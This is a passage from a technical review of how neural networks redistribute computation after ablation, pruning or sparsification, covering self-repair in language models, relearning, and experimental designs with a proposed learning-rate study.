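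Conversely, a component can be replaceable even if ablating it does harm. In the network that learned to copy and then to recall, three first-layer heads attended to the previous token, and removing them when copying was at its peak reduced it to chance. Retraining the network from the same starting weights with those three heads switched off throughout delayed copying only slightly, because other heads learned the job.

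## Removing parts of a trained model, with and without further training

Self-repair happens within a single pass through the network. It is easy to confuse with relearning, in which training continues after the removal and gradient descent rebuilds the lost function in the remaining parts. Only relearning counts as reallocation, because it changes the weights.

### Different contributions from the same weights

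Suppose an early attention head adds 4 points to the correct answer's score, and a later head follows a fixed rule of adding 80% of the gap between the score and 5. In the intact network, the later head adds 0.8, for a total of 4.8. Without the early head, the later head adds 4, so the total falls by only 0.8. The later head now contributes five times as much under the same rule.

A later component that works against the early head can also hide some of the effect of removing it. Suppose the head raises a score from 0 to 4, and a later FFN always subtracts half of the score it receives. The intact network ends at 4 − 2 = 2 and the network without the head ends at 0, so removing the head lowers the final score by only 2. Researchers call the FFN's subtraction "erasure".

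Gradient descent produced such rules during the original training but plays no part in the response. The two paths of the worked model can't repair each other because neither reads the other's output, so removing p leaves q unchanged. For the same reason, the seven second-layer heads that compensated for Head 3 in the few-shot network did so by redundancy alone.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in a language model with 32 layers and 7 billion weights. They gave it 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they measured its direct contribution to the score of the model's top answer, and how much that score dropped when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts. Without self-repair, the score should drop by at least the layer's direct contribution, and by more if later layers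 needed its output. For most layers, it dropped by less.

In one example, removing the attention block of layer 18 made the attention block of layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention blocks hardly changed. Late FFNs, which had been lowering the top answer's score, lowered it less. For removals in the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. The deeper the removed layer, the more of the response came from the FFNs, and at layer 23 almost all of it did.

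### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole attention block is drastic, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore removed one head at a time in Pythia-1B and several other models, using a million tokens from Pythia's own training data. Their measure is

self-repair = change in the correct token's score − change in the head's direct contribution

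If a head contributes 0.5 points and its removal lowers the score by 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers of every model family tested showed self-repair when removed, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Compensation ranged from none to more than the head's original contribution, in which case the prediction improved without the head. For some heads with large contributions, the size of the contribution barely predicted how much removing the head hurt the prediction.

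Part of the repair comes from a step that most analyses ignore. Before the final matrix computes the scores, a step called LayerNorm divides the stream's vector by a number S proportional to its length. A head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the vector longer. Removing the head shortens it, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number S′ and enlarges every remaining contribution:

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) · (original score) + (S/S′) · (change in the head's contribution)

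Suppose the original score is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the score by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss, even though no other component has responded.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average across many layers, though they capped extreme values to get a usable average. Elsewhere they describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair itself, which would be a smaller amount. They advise treating the figure as a sign that the effect exists.

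A few FFN neurons account for much of the remaining repair. When Rushing and Nanda removed one head from Llama-7B, the most helpful of the last FFN's 11,008 neurons made up for at least 10% of the head's contribution in more than 40% of the cases they examined. Such neurons usually lower the correct token's score in the intact model and lower it less once the head is removed. The helpful neurons also differ between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens. Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 40% of a layer's neurons also change slightly, with effects that mostly cancel out.

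### Opposition that was there before the removal

Because the results were so noisy, Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* proposes one, that the compensating units already oppose the removed component in the intact model and oppose it less when its signal weakens.

The study tested this on four models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, which judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the verdict. The researchers kept these neurons in place and shifted their signal in steps from its value on the actual statement, through a neutral midpoint, to its value on a matching statement with the opposite answer. At each step, they measured how much later units contributed to the verdict.

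The measured contributions changed roughly linearly, whereas a backup that switches on when a signal disappears should contribute a constant amount at first and then jump. Lines fitted to three steps predicted the contributions at two further steps with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model. Of the 81 later units that the core neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of those, 52 opposed the core neurons and 16 passed their signal on.

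The study covers one task and one output position, and the researchers chose units that write words related to truth or falsehood, so the proportion of opposing units may be unusual. The study attributes at most 4.5% of the response it checked to rescaling, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate. The intervention may explain the difference, because reversing one neuron's signal doesn't necessarily shorten the stream's vector the way removing a head does.

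*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) separated the sources of repair on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". Retrieval heads copy the right name from the sentence, and later copy-suppression heads lower the score of the name the model is about to predict. In GPT-2 XL, removing the ten strongest retrieval heads led to 0.97 points of repair. Weaker suppression supplied 0.32 points, the net response of all other heads and FFNs supplied 0.51, and rescaling supplied the rest, about 0.14.

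The 0.51 is a sum over every other component, so it can include smaller opposing contributions from FFN neurons as well as larger contributions from heads. It therefore doesn't establish that dedicated backup components became active.

Gupta and colleagues also compared six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion weights, all trained on the same data in the same order. When the removed heads had contributed 0.5 points, the smallest model offset the entire loss and ended slightly above its original score, while the largest remained 0.38 points below its own. Before any damage, suppression had been taking away 1.1 points in the smallest model and 0.2 in the largest, so the smallest had much more to release. The response of other attention heads was also weaker in larger models. For removals worth about 0.8 points, it covered around 80% of the loss that remained after the release of suppression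 in the smallest model and 9% in the largest.

Spare capacity alone doesn't predict this trend. A 12-billion-weight model has far more heads and neurons that could compensate, yet it repairs less on this task. Repair also occurs when heads are damaged but left running. Storing the weights of ten retrieval heads in the smallest model at a deliberately poor 4-bit precision reduced those heads' contribution by 1.70 points but the output by only 0.54.

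### Why training might produce self-repair

Language models don't have to work with missing heads in normal use, so it isn't obvious why training would prepare for their loss. The researchers who found backup heads in GPT-2 Small suspected that dropout was the cause. But McGrath and colleagues studied a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent may sometimes break a component by accident, which they call "natural dropout", and that this would favor networks that tolerate damage. They mention superposition, the packing of more features into a layer than it has neurons, as another possible cause.

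Rushing and Nanda discuss the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer treats the stream as a draft of the answer and reduces the remaining error. Several heads could then do the same job. The earliest one does it and leaves no error for the others to reduce, so if it is removed, a later head can do the job instead. Two findings support this hypothesis. The backup heads in the name task also copy names themselves in other kinds of text, and one head in GPT-2 Medium contributes less when the experimenters add its own output to its input beforehand, as if the job were already done.

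Rushing and Nanda informally observe that induction heads and heads that attend to the previous token don't seem to be repaired, which counts against the hypothesis. Gong and colleagues have since found signs of repair there. They removed a set of heads, then also held one candidate backup at its original output so that it could not respond. They measured the candidate's repair as the further drop in performance. They ran 12 tests, including the removal of induction heads, and in 11 of them the growth in a candidate's importance after the first removal correlated positively with its measured repair. The repair could be small despite a positive correlation, so both findings may be correct.

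The iterative account resembles the race between components, but the losing path in the worked model would make a poor backup. It stays small because the winner leaves it too little error to learn from, whereas a head that can take over immediately must already have learned the job. Text in which the earlier head stays inactive could have provided the error to learn from. This would fit the backup heads that copy names elsewhere, but nobody has shown that they learned this way.

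Gupta and colleagues offer a different explanation for suppression. In the four smaller Pythia models, the right name's lead over the wrong one rises above its final value in the middle layers and then falls back, and suppression may develop to correct this overshoot. In four Pythia models that they examined at several stages of training, suppression broadly followed the size of the overshoot, with both growing together in some cases and both staying weak in others. They observed these stages without intervening, so a third factor could drive both. If this explanation is right, repair is a side effect of a correction that the intact network needs anyway. The repair from LayerNorm is also a side effect, in this case of how the network scales its residual stream.

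### Relearning after pruning

Training does change the weights in Lo, Cohen and Barez's *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024). They took small language models fine-tuned to find names of people, places and organizations in text, and ranked all neurons by how strongly they responded to location names. They set the weights of the top half to zero, then retrained the model for eight epochs. The table gives the F1 score for all types of name. F1 combines the share of names the model finds with the share of its finds that are correct, and has a maximum of 1.

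| Stage | DistilBERT, location neurons removed | DistilGPT2, location neurons removed | DistilGPT2, random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| Two epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| Eight epochs of retraining | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost nearly all of its performance when half of its neurons were pruned, then regained almost all of it within two epochs of further training. Its score on locations alone fell from 0.959 to 0.049 and recovered to 0.941. Removing neurons that respond to people's names had a similar effect. The remaining half of the neurons was evidently enough for the task, so it had capacity it wasn't using before the pruning.

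DistilGPT2 is a less convincing case. Removing its location neurons did little damage, and retraining raised the score well above where it started, so the extra epochs must have improved the model for reasons unrelated to repair. The original fine-tuning lasted only three epochs, and the right comparison would have been an unpruned model with the same extra training. Removing random neurons did more damage than removing the location neurons, so the location neurons can't have been the ones this model depended on most.

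The worked model reproduces the quick recovery. Suppose two paths have settled at p = 0.25 and q = 0.75, and an experimenter deletes q. The error jumps from 0 to 0.75, and p starts to grow again. Because p has already learned part of the task, it passes 0.98 after about 2.5 units of time, whereas a path starting at 0.01 would need about 4.2. Similarly, Lo and colleagues found that the DistilBERT neurons that came to respond to locations after retraining tended to have responded to related words before, although the scatter is wide and they warn against drawing a firm link. One neuron in layer 5 had responded most strongly to words including "1970", "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After retraining it responded to "Maltese" and "Malaysian", and still to "Bronze" and "Egyptian".

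The claim that the concept moved to earlier layers has weaker support. In DistilBERT (layers numbered 0 to 6), layer 6 had the largest share of location-selective neurons before pruning, at 22%. After retraining, its share was 9%, and layer 4 had the largest share, at 20%, up from 13.5%. But selectivity here is a rank among all the neurons in the model, so some neurons rank highest however weakly they respond. Pruning had also removed the top-ranked neurons, many of them in the last layers, which left fewer candidates there. When the concept was people's names, layers 5 and 6 still had the highest average ranks after retraining, so that concept had spread more than it had moved.

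The published layer figures for DistilGPT2 conflict. The unpruned model has 26% of its selective neurons in layer 6 in the results for removing location neurons, but 7% in the results for removing random neurons. In the larger GPT-2, the concept ended up spread fairly evenly across the layers.

Some of the recovery could also have come from the pruned neurons themselves, because Lo and colleagues describe setting the weights to zero but not holding them there. In the worked model, a path whose two weights are both exactly zero never recovers, because each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight. If only one of them is zero, the path regrows as soon as there is an error to correct. The layer figures can't show whether the pruned neurons regrew, because they leave those neurons out.

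### Penalizing attention connections

Pruning removes parts of a model and then lets further training repair the damage. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead continued training already trained models under a penalty on the number of connections between tokens. Ordinary attention gives every accessible position a weight above zero, so it never fully cuts a connection. The researchers added a random gate to each connection. The gate opens with a probability that depends on how well the query matches the key, and it blocks the connection completely when closed.

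Training then minimizes the expected number of open gates under the constraint that the prediction loss stays below a target. An automatically adjusted multiplier shifts weight toward the penalty on open gates while the loss is under the target, and toward accurate prediction when the loss rises above it.

| | GPT-2 (124 million weights) | OLMo (7 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss before | 3.48 | 2.24 |
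| Target | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Loss after | 3.501 | 2.287 |
| Connections kept | 0.22% | 0.44% |

If these percentages refer to the connections a head is allowed to use, an average GPT-2 head keeps about five connections in a 64-token sequence, and an average OLMo head keeps slightly more than one per token in a 512-token sequence. OLMo's loss rises by only 0.047, so the model gives the correct next token a probability about 5% lower on geometric average.

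The computation those connections performed could have moved into the FFNs or into the remaining connections, or it may have been unnecessary. An FFN can't read other positions, so it can't fully replace a connection. It could only take over processing that attention used to do on retrieved information, or replace a lookup in the text with a prediction based on information stored in its weights.

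Much of the computation was probably unnecessary. Most of the connections in ordinary attention carry tiny weights, so cutting 99.6% of them removes far less than 99.6% of the information. The eight heads that Singh and colleagues studied shared a task that one could have done alone, and the larger models show similar redundancy. On a task that requires copying a letter from earlier in the text, Draye and colleagues needed 61 heads to account for 90% of the ordinary GPT-2's preference for the right answer, but only nine in the sparse version.

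These counts don't show whether training removed idle heads or concentrated work in the nine. Draye and colleagues fine-tuned all of GPT-2's weights, so the surviving heads could have taken on new jobs, and the FFNs could have changed too. They report that the sparse circuits have fewer heads and fewer FFNs, which would count against a shift into FFNs. But the task-by-task counts cover only heads and connections, and the study doesn't compare how much the FFNs contributed to the answer's score before and after fine-tuning. Two runs would narrow this down. Applying the final pattern of open gates to the original weights, with no training, would measure how much the training had to rebuild. Repeating the training with the FFNs frozen would show whether they had to change.

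The training objective drove the change by penalizing connections, much as weight decay in the worked model keeps shifting work between paths after the error is gone. A hard capacity limit was not the cause, because with all its gates open, the altered attention computes the same thing as the original. Different learning speeds alone do not explain the change either.

### Pruned image classifiers

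Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but not Simpler*, used DeiT-III, an image-classification transformer, to test whether removing weights makes a network's computation simpler to trace. Zhang removed up to 90% of the weights, choosing those that were small or received weak inputs, then trained the rest for two epochs while holding the removed weights at zero. Gradient descent could therefore redistribute computation, but only among the remaining weights.

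With 70% removed, accuracy fell from 83.7% to 80.4% after two epochs of retraining. An unpruned copy given the same retraining fell to 81.6%, so retraining alone accounts for 2.1 of the 3.3 points lost. If we compared a pruned and retrained network only with the original, we would attribute to pruning changes that the extra training caused.

For each of 100 image categories, Zhang searched for a circuit, a small set of units that still recognizes the category when all other units are fixed at their average output. In a first comparison, the circuits of the 70%-pruned network contained 12.9% of all connections, compared with 32.4% in the original network, but 41.6% of the units, compared with 29.0%. Zhang interpreted this as computation spreading over more units because each one could do less.

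The drop in connections is smaller than pruning alone would produce. If the original circuits had stayed the same and lost 70% of their connections, they would have kept about 9.7% of the total, not 12.9%. The pruned network's circuits therefore contain a larger share of the surviving connections.

Most of the difference in units disappeared when a revised analysis required each pair of circuits to be equally faithful to the full networks they came from. The pruned networks' circuits were then larger than the original's by only 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points of all units, and the extra units were mostly in the FFNs and the outputs of attention. The circuits of the unpruned copy with the same extra training were also larger than the original's, by 0.24 points, but 0.58 points smaller than those of the 70%-pruned network. Choosing weights to remove by size alone enlarged the circuits by 2.1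 points, so the selection rule matters more than pruning itself.

Even this small enlargement may be partly an artifact. Pruned networks lose more accuracy when some of their units are set to their average outputs, so a circuit may need extra units to compensate. Zhang repeated the test on 20 categories, replacing the other units' outputs with their values on an image from another category. The circuits were still 1.1 points larger in a 70%-pruned network trained to imitate the original, but the difference in a 90%-pruned network was too small to distinguish from zero. Simple classifiers trained on the networks' internal activations also gave no evidence, up to 70% pruning, that information about the categories had spread over more units.

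Any redistribution in these networks was therefore slight. The unpruned copy separates the effect of pruning from that of ordinary fine-tuning, but it doesn't separate the immediate effect of deleting weights from the effect of the two epochs of retraining that followed. Testing a pruned network without retraining would separate those two.

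## Which experiments separate the two explanations

Studies so far have used eight kinds of intervention, several of which give the same result whichever explanation is right. In the table, the restricted part is the component that researchers made sparse, narrow or otherwise limited, and the rival is the component that may do the restricted part's work instead.

| Intervention | Prediction if the restricted part has a hard limit | Prediction if the parts compete during training | Cases that tried it |
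|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the rival | The restricted part fails, however long it trains | The restricted part learns the task, perhaps slowly | Adding 7, modular addition, counting |
| Ablate the rival throughout training | Same as above | Same as above | Few-shot labels with eight heads |
| Ablate the rival after training | Accuracy drops | Accuracy drops | Adding 7, few-shot labels, pretrained language models |
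| Widen only the restricted part | Its share rises until the work fits | Its share rises if a wider part learns faster | Adding 7 with wide experts, labels and other tasks with wider FFNs, the recall model for Markov chains |
| Speed up the restricted part or slow its rival, with the forward pass unchanged | The restricted part still stops at its limit | Its share rises | Markov chains |
| Give the restricted part a head start | It still stops at its limit | It keeps a larger share | Labels to memorize or copy, through chance differences in starting weights |
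| Freeze the rival, then release it | The rival takes over the work beyond the limit | The rival learns little, because little error remains | Deep linear networks with two pathways |
| Train much longer | The restricted part never takes over | It may take over, for example under weight decay | Labels to memorize or copy, Markov chains |

Ablating the competing component after training does little to separate the two explanations, because the network loses the computation whether the restricted component could not learn it or never had to. Training for much longer is informative only if the restricted component eventually takes over the computation, which rules out a hard capacity limit. If it does not take over, the training may still have been too short.

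The three most informative interventions are freezing the competing component, changing how fast one component learns, and giving one component a head start in training. None of them changes the size of the restricted component.

### Freezing the rival

If the restricted part learns the task while the other part stays frozen, it has no hard limit on that task. The sparse FFN learned adding 7 this way. The test is less clear-cut when accuracy is high but not perfect. In Smithline and Mascioli's counting networks, the dense design reaches 99.96% accuracy when both blocks train and 96.6% when the FFN is frozen, which is about 85 times as many errors. Attention might have a hard limit that affects only the hardest sequences, or 1,000 epochs of training might have been too few. A learning curve would help distinguish these, because if accuracy is still improving when training ends, the run hasn't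 established a limit.

Passing the test shows only that the restricted part could have done the work, and a separate experiment has to show why it didn't.

### Changing one part's speed

To slow the induction head in the Markov chain networks, Gibson and colleagues replaced each attention weight A on the previous state with

w·A + (1 − w)·A*

where A* is a copy of A that the gradient calculation treats as a constant. The two terms add up to A, so the output stays the same, but the gradient flows only through the first term. With w = 0.1, a tenth of it reaches the weights, which was enough to roughly double the threshold between memorizing and generalizing.

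Slowing the restricted part can't reveal a capacity limit, as the worked model showed. The experimenter has to speed that part up or slow the competing part, as Gibson and colleagues did.

### Giving one part a head start

In Nguyen and Reddy's theory, the number of items above which a network copies labels instead of memorizing them depends on β₀, the starting strength of attention's matching:

threshold ∝ N^1.43 · e^(−1.43·β₀)

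Here N is the number of labeled examples in the context. Raising β₀ by 0.5 should therefore cut the threshold roughly in half without changing how many labels the FFN can store. The evidence for the role of β₀ comes from numerical solutions of the simplified model and from how random seeds split near the threshold. A direct test would set β₀ to chosen values in the full transformer and measure how the threshold moves, but the paper doesn't include one.

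Giving a component a head start can also change how fast it learns. Gibson and colleagues found that attention's matching strength grows faster when the attention and embedding matrices start out larger, because the strength is a product of several of those matrices. A head-start experiment can still test whether capacity or training decides the outcome, since neither the early lead nor the faster growth affects capacity. But it doesn't by itself separate the effect of the early lead from that of the faster growth.

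Temporarily freezing the competing component, as Kleinman and colleagues did in deep linear networks, also gives the restricted part a head start. In the addition networks, one could freeze attention for the first 1,000 of the 10,000 training steps. But the FFN would then learn to use the output of random attention, and some of what it learned might become useless once attention started to change.

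### Three ways to ablate, three answers

Replacing a block's output with zero, its mean, or its output on another input (resampling) can lead to three different conclusions. Suppose an addition network should write the digit 4. Attention gives 4 a score of 1 and always gives 0 a score of 1.5. The FFN adds 2 to the score of the correct digit and always subtracts 1.5 from the score of 0, so the intact network answers 4 by a wide margin.

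- With the FFN's output set to zero, the digit 0 has the highest score and the network answers 0.
- With the FFN's mean output, the subtraction from the digit 0 remains, and every digit gets the same 0.2 points if all ten are equally common. The network answers 4.
- With the FFN's output from an input whose answer is 7, the digit 7 gets 2 points and the network answers 7.

Zeroing the FFN's output removes everything it supplies, including constant corrections. Replacing the output with its mean removes only what varies with the input. Resampling the output from another input also adds evidence for a wrong answer, so it tests whether attention can outweigh a misleading FFN.

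Zeroing and resampling the FFN also give conflicting results in the dense addition networks. Zeroing it leaves about 10% accuracy at every output digit, but swapping in its output from an input that needs a different operation changes only about a tenth of the predictions at the tens place. The network evidently depends on something in the FFN's output that the two inputs share. Used alone, zeroing would suggest that the FFN makes the decision, while resampling would suggest that it hardly matters.

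Zeroing a useful component can even make it look harmful. In language models, removing a head usually shrinks the number by which LayerNorm divides the residual stream, which enlarges what remains. Rushing and Nanda measured this for one head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most. The divisor shrank on 90.7% of those tokens when the head's output was resampled, 98.8% when it was replaced by its mean and 100% when it was zeroed.

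If the correct token's score is 15, the head supplies 0.5 of it and the rescaling enlarges everything else by 4%, removing the head subtracts 0.5 and the rescaling adds 0.58, so the score rises by 0.08 even though the head was helpful. Rushing and Nanda saw such increases for a head in the last layer, where no later component could have compensated, though zeroing doesn't always have such a strong effect. The main addition networks leave out the rescaling step, so they avoid this problem.

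Ablation scores can also mislead when some answers are much more common than others. In the addition task, the thousands digit is 0 for 993 of the 1,000 inputs. A network that always writes 0 there and gets a tenth of the other digits right by guessing scores 0.25 × 99.3% + 0.75 × 10% = 32.3%. With attention zeroed, the dense networks also get 32.3% of the digits right, and the MoE networks get 16.8%. The dense FFN may therefore do no arithmetic without attention, so its higher score is weak evidence that it does more than the MoE FFN. Smithline and Mascioli warn that the score for the thousands digit may only reflect how common the answer 0 is. Experiments should compare the ablated accuracies with this baseline, digit by digit.

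*Every Ablation Is a Dose* shifts a component's signal in steps, and Singh and colleagues left only one head on. Both methods describe the trained network better than removing one component at a time, but neither shows why training divided the work as it did.

### Attribution without ablation, and its own faults

Accuracy after ablation shouldn't be the only measure of reallocation, because it missed the shift towards attention in the sparse counting networks.

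Direct logit attribution keeps the network intact, but it can credit a block for a change that has no effect on the predictions. Suppose the FFN adds 5 points to the score of every digit. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so the predictions don't change, yet the FFN's share of the correct digit's score goes up. Rushing and Nanda avoid this by subtracting the average score over all possible tokens. The same correction in an addition network would measure how much each block raises the correct digit's score relative to the average digit's.

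Percentage shares can also mislead when a block lowers the correct answer's score. If attention adds 8 points and the FFN subtracts 2, attention supplies 133% of the total, so the contributions in points should be reported with the percentages. In the addition networks, the current token's embedding also adds to the scores, which makes three contributions to report.

### Width changes speed as well as capacity

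Smithline and Mascioli's narrow FFN controls for capacity, but narrowing a block also changes how fast it learns, as their modular addition runs show. The ordinary dense FFN, with 512 hidden units, reached 99% accuracy on new pairs in three of five runs, after about 20,000 epochs on average. A dense FFN with 128 units reached it in four of five runs, after about 30,000 epochs. An MoE that also gave each token 128 units reached it in all five runs, after about 10,000 epochs.

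Narrowing the dense FFN thus slowed learning, and dividing the tokens among experts of the same width sped it up. If the same held for adding 7, it would count against the idea that attention takes over computation because sparse FFNs learn more slowly. But these figures measure how long a network takes to generalize under strong weight decay, often long after it has memorized the training pairs. The race between blocks depends on how quickly each one reduces the error early in training, which Smithline and Mascioli didn't measure.

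On the same task, MoE networks with frozen random routers needed about 25,000 to 40,000 epochs to generalize, far more than those with trained routers, and one of the five never did. Yet accuracy without the FFN was similar for both kinds of router. Networks can therefore take very different amounts of time to solve a task and still divide the work between attention and the FFN similarly, at least on a task where attention can hardly replace the FFN.

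Separating width from speed would require measuring how fast an FFN of each width learns on its own, with attention frozen. Singh and colleagues used clamping for a similar purpose. They fixed the other parts of an induction head's circuit and found that more characters in the data slowed the learning of matching but not of copying, while more labels did the reverse. If a narrow FFN learned at half the speed of a wide one, the experimenter could raise its learning rate until the two learned equally fast. Any remaining difference in the division of work would then have to come from something other than that speed.

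This calibration is imperfect because a part's speed alone doesn't fully predict its role in a larger network, as the eight heads in the few-shot task showed.

### Rescaled gradients under Adam

Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so it largely cancels a uniform rescaling of a block's gradients. But weak, noisy gradients can still slow a block's training.

When Gibson and colleagues used AdamW to train a network to predict only the state after the full sequence, the induction head still formed later with longer sequences. They attribute the delay to sampling noise from the small batches of 64 sequences.

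Changing the learning rate avoids the cancellation because Adam multiplies by the rate after dividing by its running estimate of the gradient's magnitude. Weight decay would complicate the test, but the addition networks were trained without it.

### A proposed learning-rate experiment

The following experiment is a proposal. Smithline and Mascioli trained every block at the same learning rate, 0.001, so they didn't run it. Of the cases compared here, the gradient reweighting in the Markov chain networks is the closest, but it slowed one attention pattern, and the researchers measured a threshold instead of a share.

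The experiment uses the MoE network that adds 7, with four experts of 64 hidden units and one expert per token. The experts train at a quarter, half, one, two and four times the base learning rate, while attention, the embeddings and the router stay at a learning rate of 0.001. The main measurement is attention's share of the correct digit's score in the intact network, after subtracting the average score over all possible outputs. In the published runs, without this subtraction, the share is about 60% for the MoE and 40% for the dense network.

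The share should be measured both at the end of training and when each network first reaches a fixed loss, because a network with slow experts would be at an earlier stage of learning than the others when training ends.

Three additional sets of runs would make the result interpretable:

- Training the experts with attention frozen, at all five rates, would check that a higher rate really makes them learn faster.
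- Lowering attention's rate to a quarter gives the same ratio as raising the experts' rate fourfold, but without large steps. If the two settings give very different shares, instability may be responsible, as in the large-step experiments of Kim and Lee.
- Training the dense network at the same five rates would show how much its division of work responds to speed when the FFN has its full width.

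The invented figures below illustrate four possible outcomes for attention's share.

| Outcome | ¼ rate | ½ rate | Base rate | 2× rate | 4× rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed decides | 78% | 69% | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| Speed has no effect | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Mixed | 78% | 69% | 60% | 52% | 52% |
| Faster experts help attention | 50% | 55% | 60% | 65% | 70% |

If attention's share falls steadily as the experts learn faster and reaches the dense network's 40%, that would be direct evidence for the conjecture that gradient descent causes the reallocation. The experts have the same width throughout, so a lack of capacity couldn't explain the change. In the two-path model with idealized Adam, the same five learning rates would reduce the share of the path representing attention from 90% to 10%. The real blocks can only partly replace each other, so a smaller change would still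 fit the conjecture.

*Speed has no effect.* The share stays near 60%, even though the experts learn at different speeds in the runs with attention frozen. The race would then be a poor explanation for these networks. The frozen runs already exclude a hard limit, so this result would leave the weaker capacity explanation, in which narrow experts make good solutions harder to reach. If the dense network's share didn't respond to speed either, the two blocks might not compete on this task at all.

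In the mixed outcome, attention's share falls at first, then levels off above 40%. This resembles the capped path in the worked model, where speed sets the share until the path reaches its limit. In the invented figures, faster learning removes 8 of the 20 points between the MoE and the dense network. The other 12 remain however fast the experts learn, and would be the best estimate of the effect of narrow, partitioned experts apart from their speed. The runs with a lower learning rate for attention matter most here, because unstable training at four times the base rate could also produce a plateau.

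Attention's share rises with the experts' learning rate. Theories in which the blocks only compete don't predict this, but it could happen if experts that learned faster improved the embeddings that attention also uses. The copying and recall strategies that share a second layer help each other in a similar way.

The number of seeds needed depends on how much the share varies between runs. The published figure for spread is for accuracy without the FFN, which has a standard deviation of 12.5 points across the five MoE runs. By a common rule of thumb, an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups requires about 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)² runs in each. With a standard deviation of 12.5 points, detecting a 20-point difference requires 7 seeds per rate, and a 10-point difference requires 25. Five seeds would reliably detect only differences of about 22 points or more,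 which is larger than the whole gap between the MoE and dense networks in attention's share.

The mixed outcome needs the most seeds, because it depends on whether the share keeps falling as the rate rises from two to four times the base rate. Detecting a 10-point fall over that range takes about 25 seeds per rate, or 125 MoE networks, plus 125 dense ones for comparison. Attribution may vary less than ablated accuracy, in which case fewer seeds would be enough. A pilot with five seeds per rate would give a first estimate of how much attribution varies. Using the same set of starting weights at every rate would also remove some of the variation by allowing comparisons within each seed.
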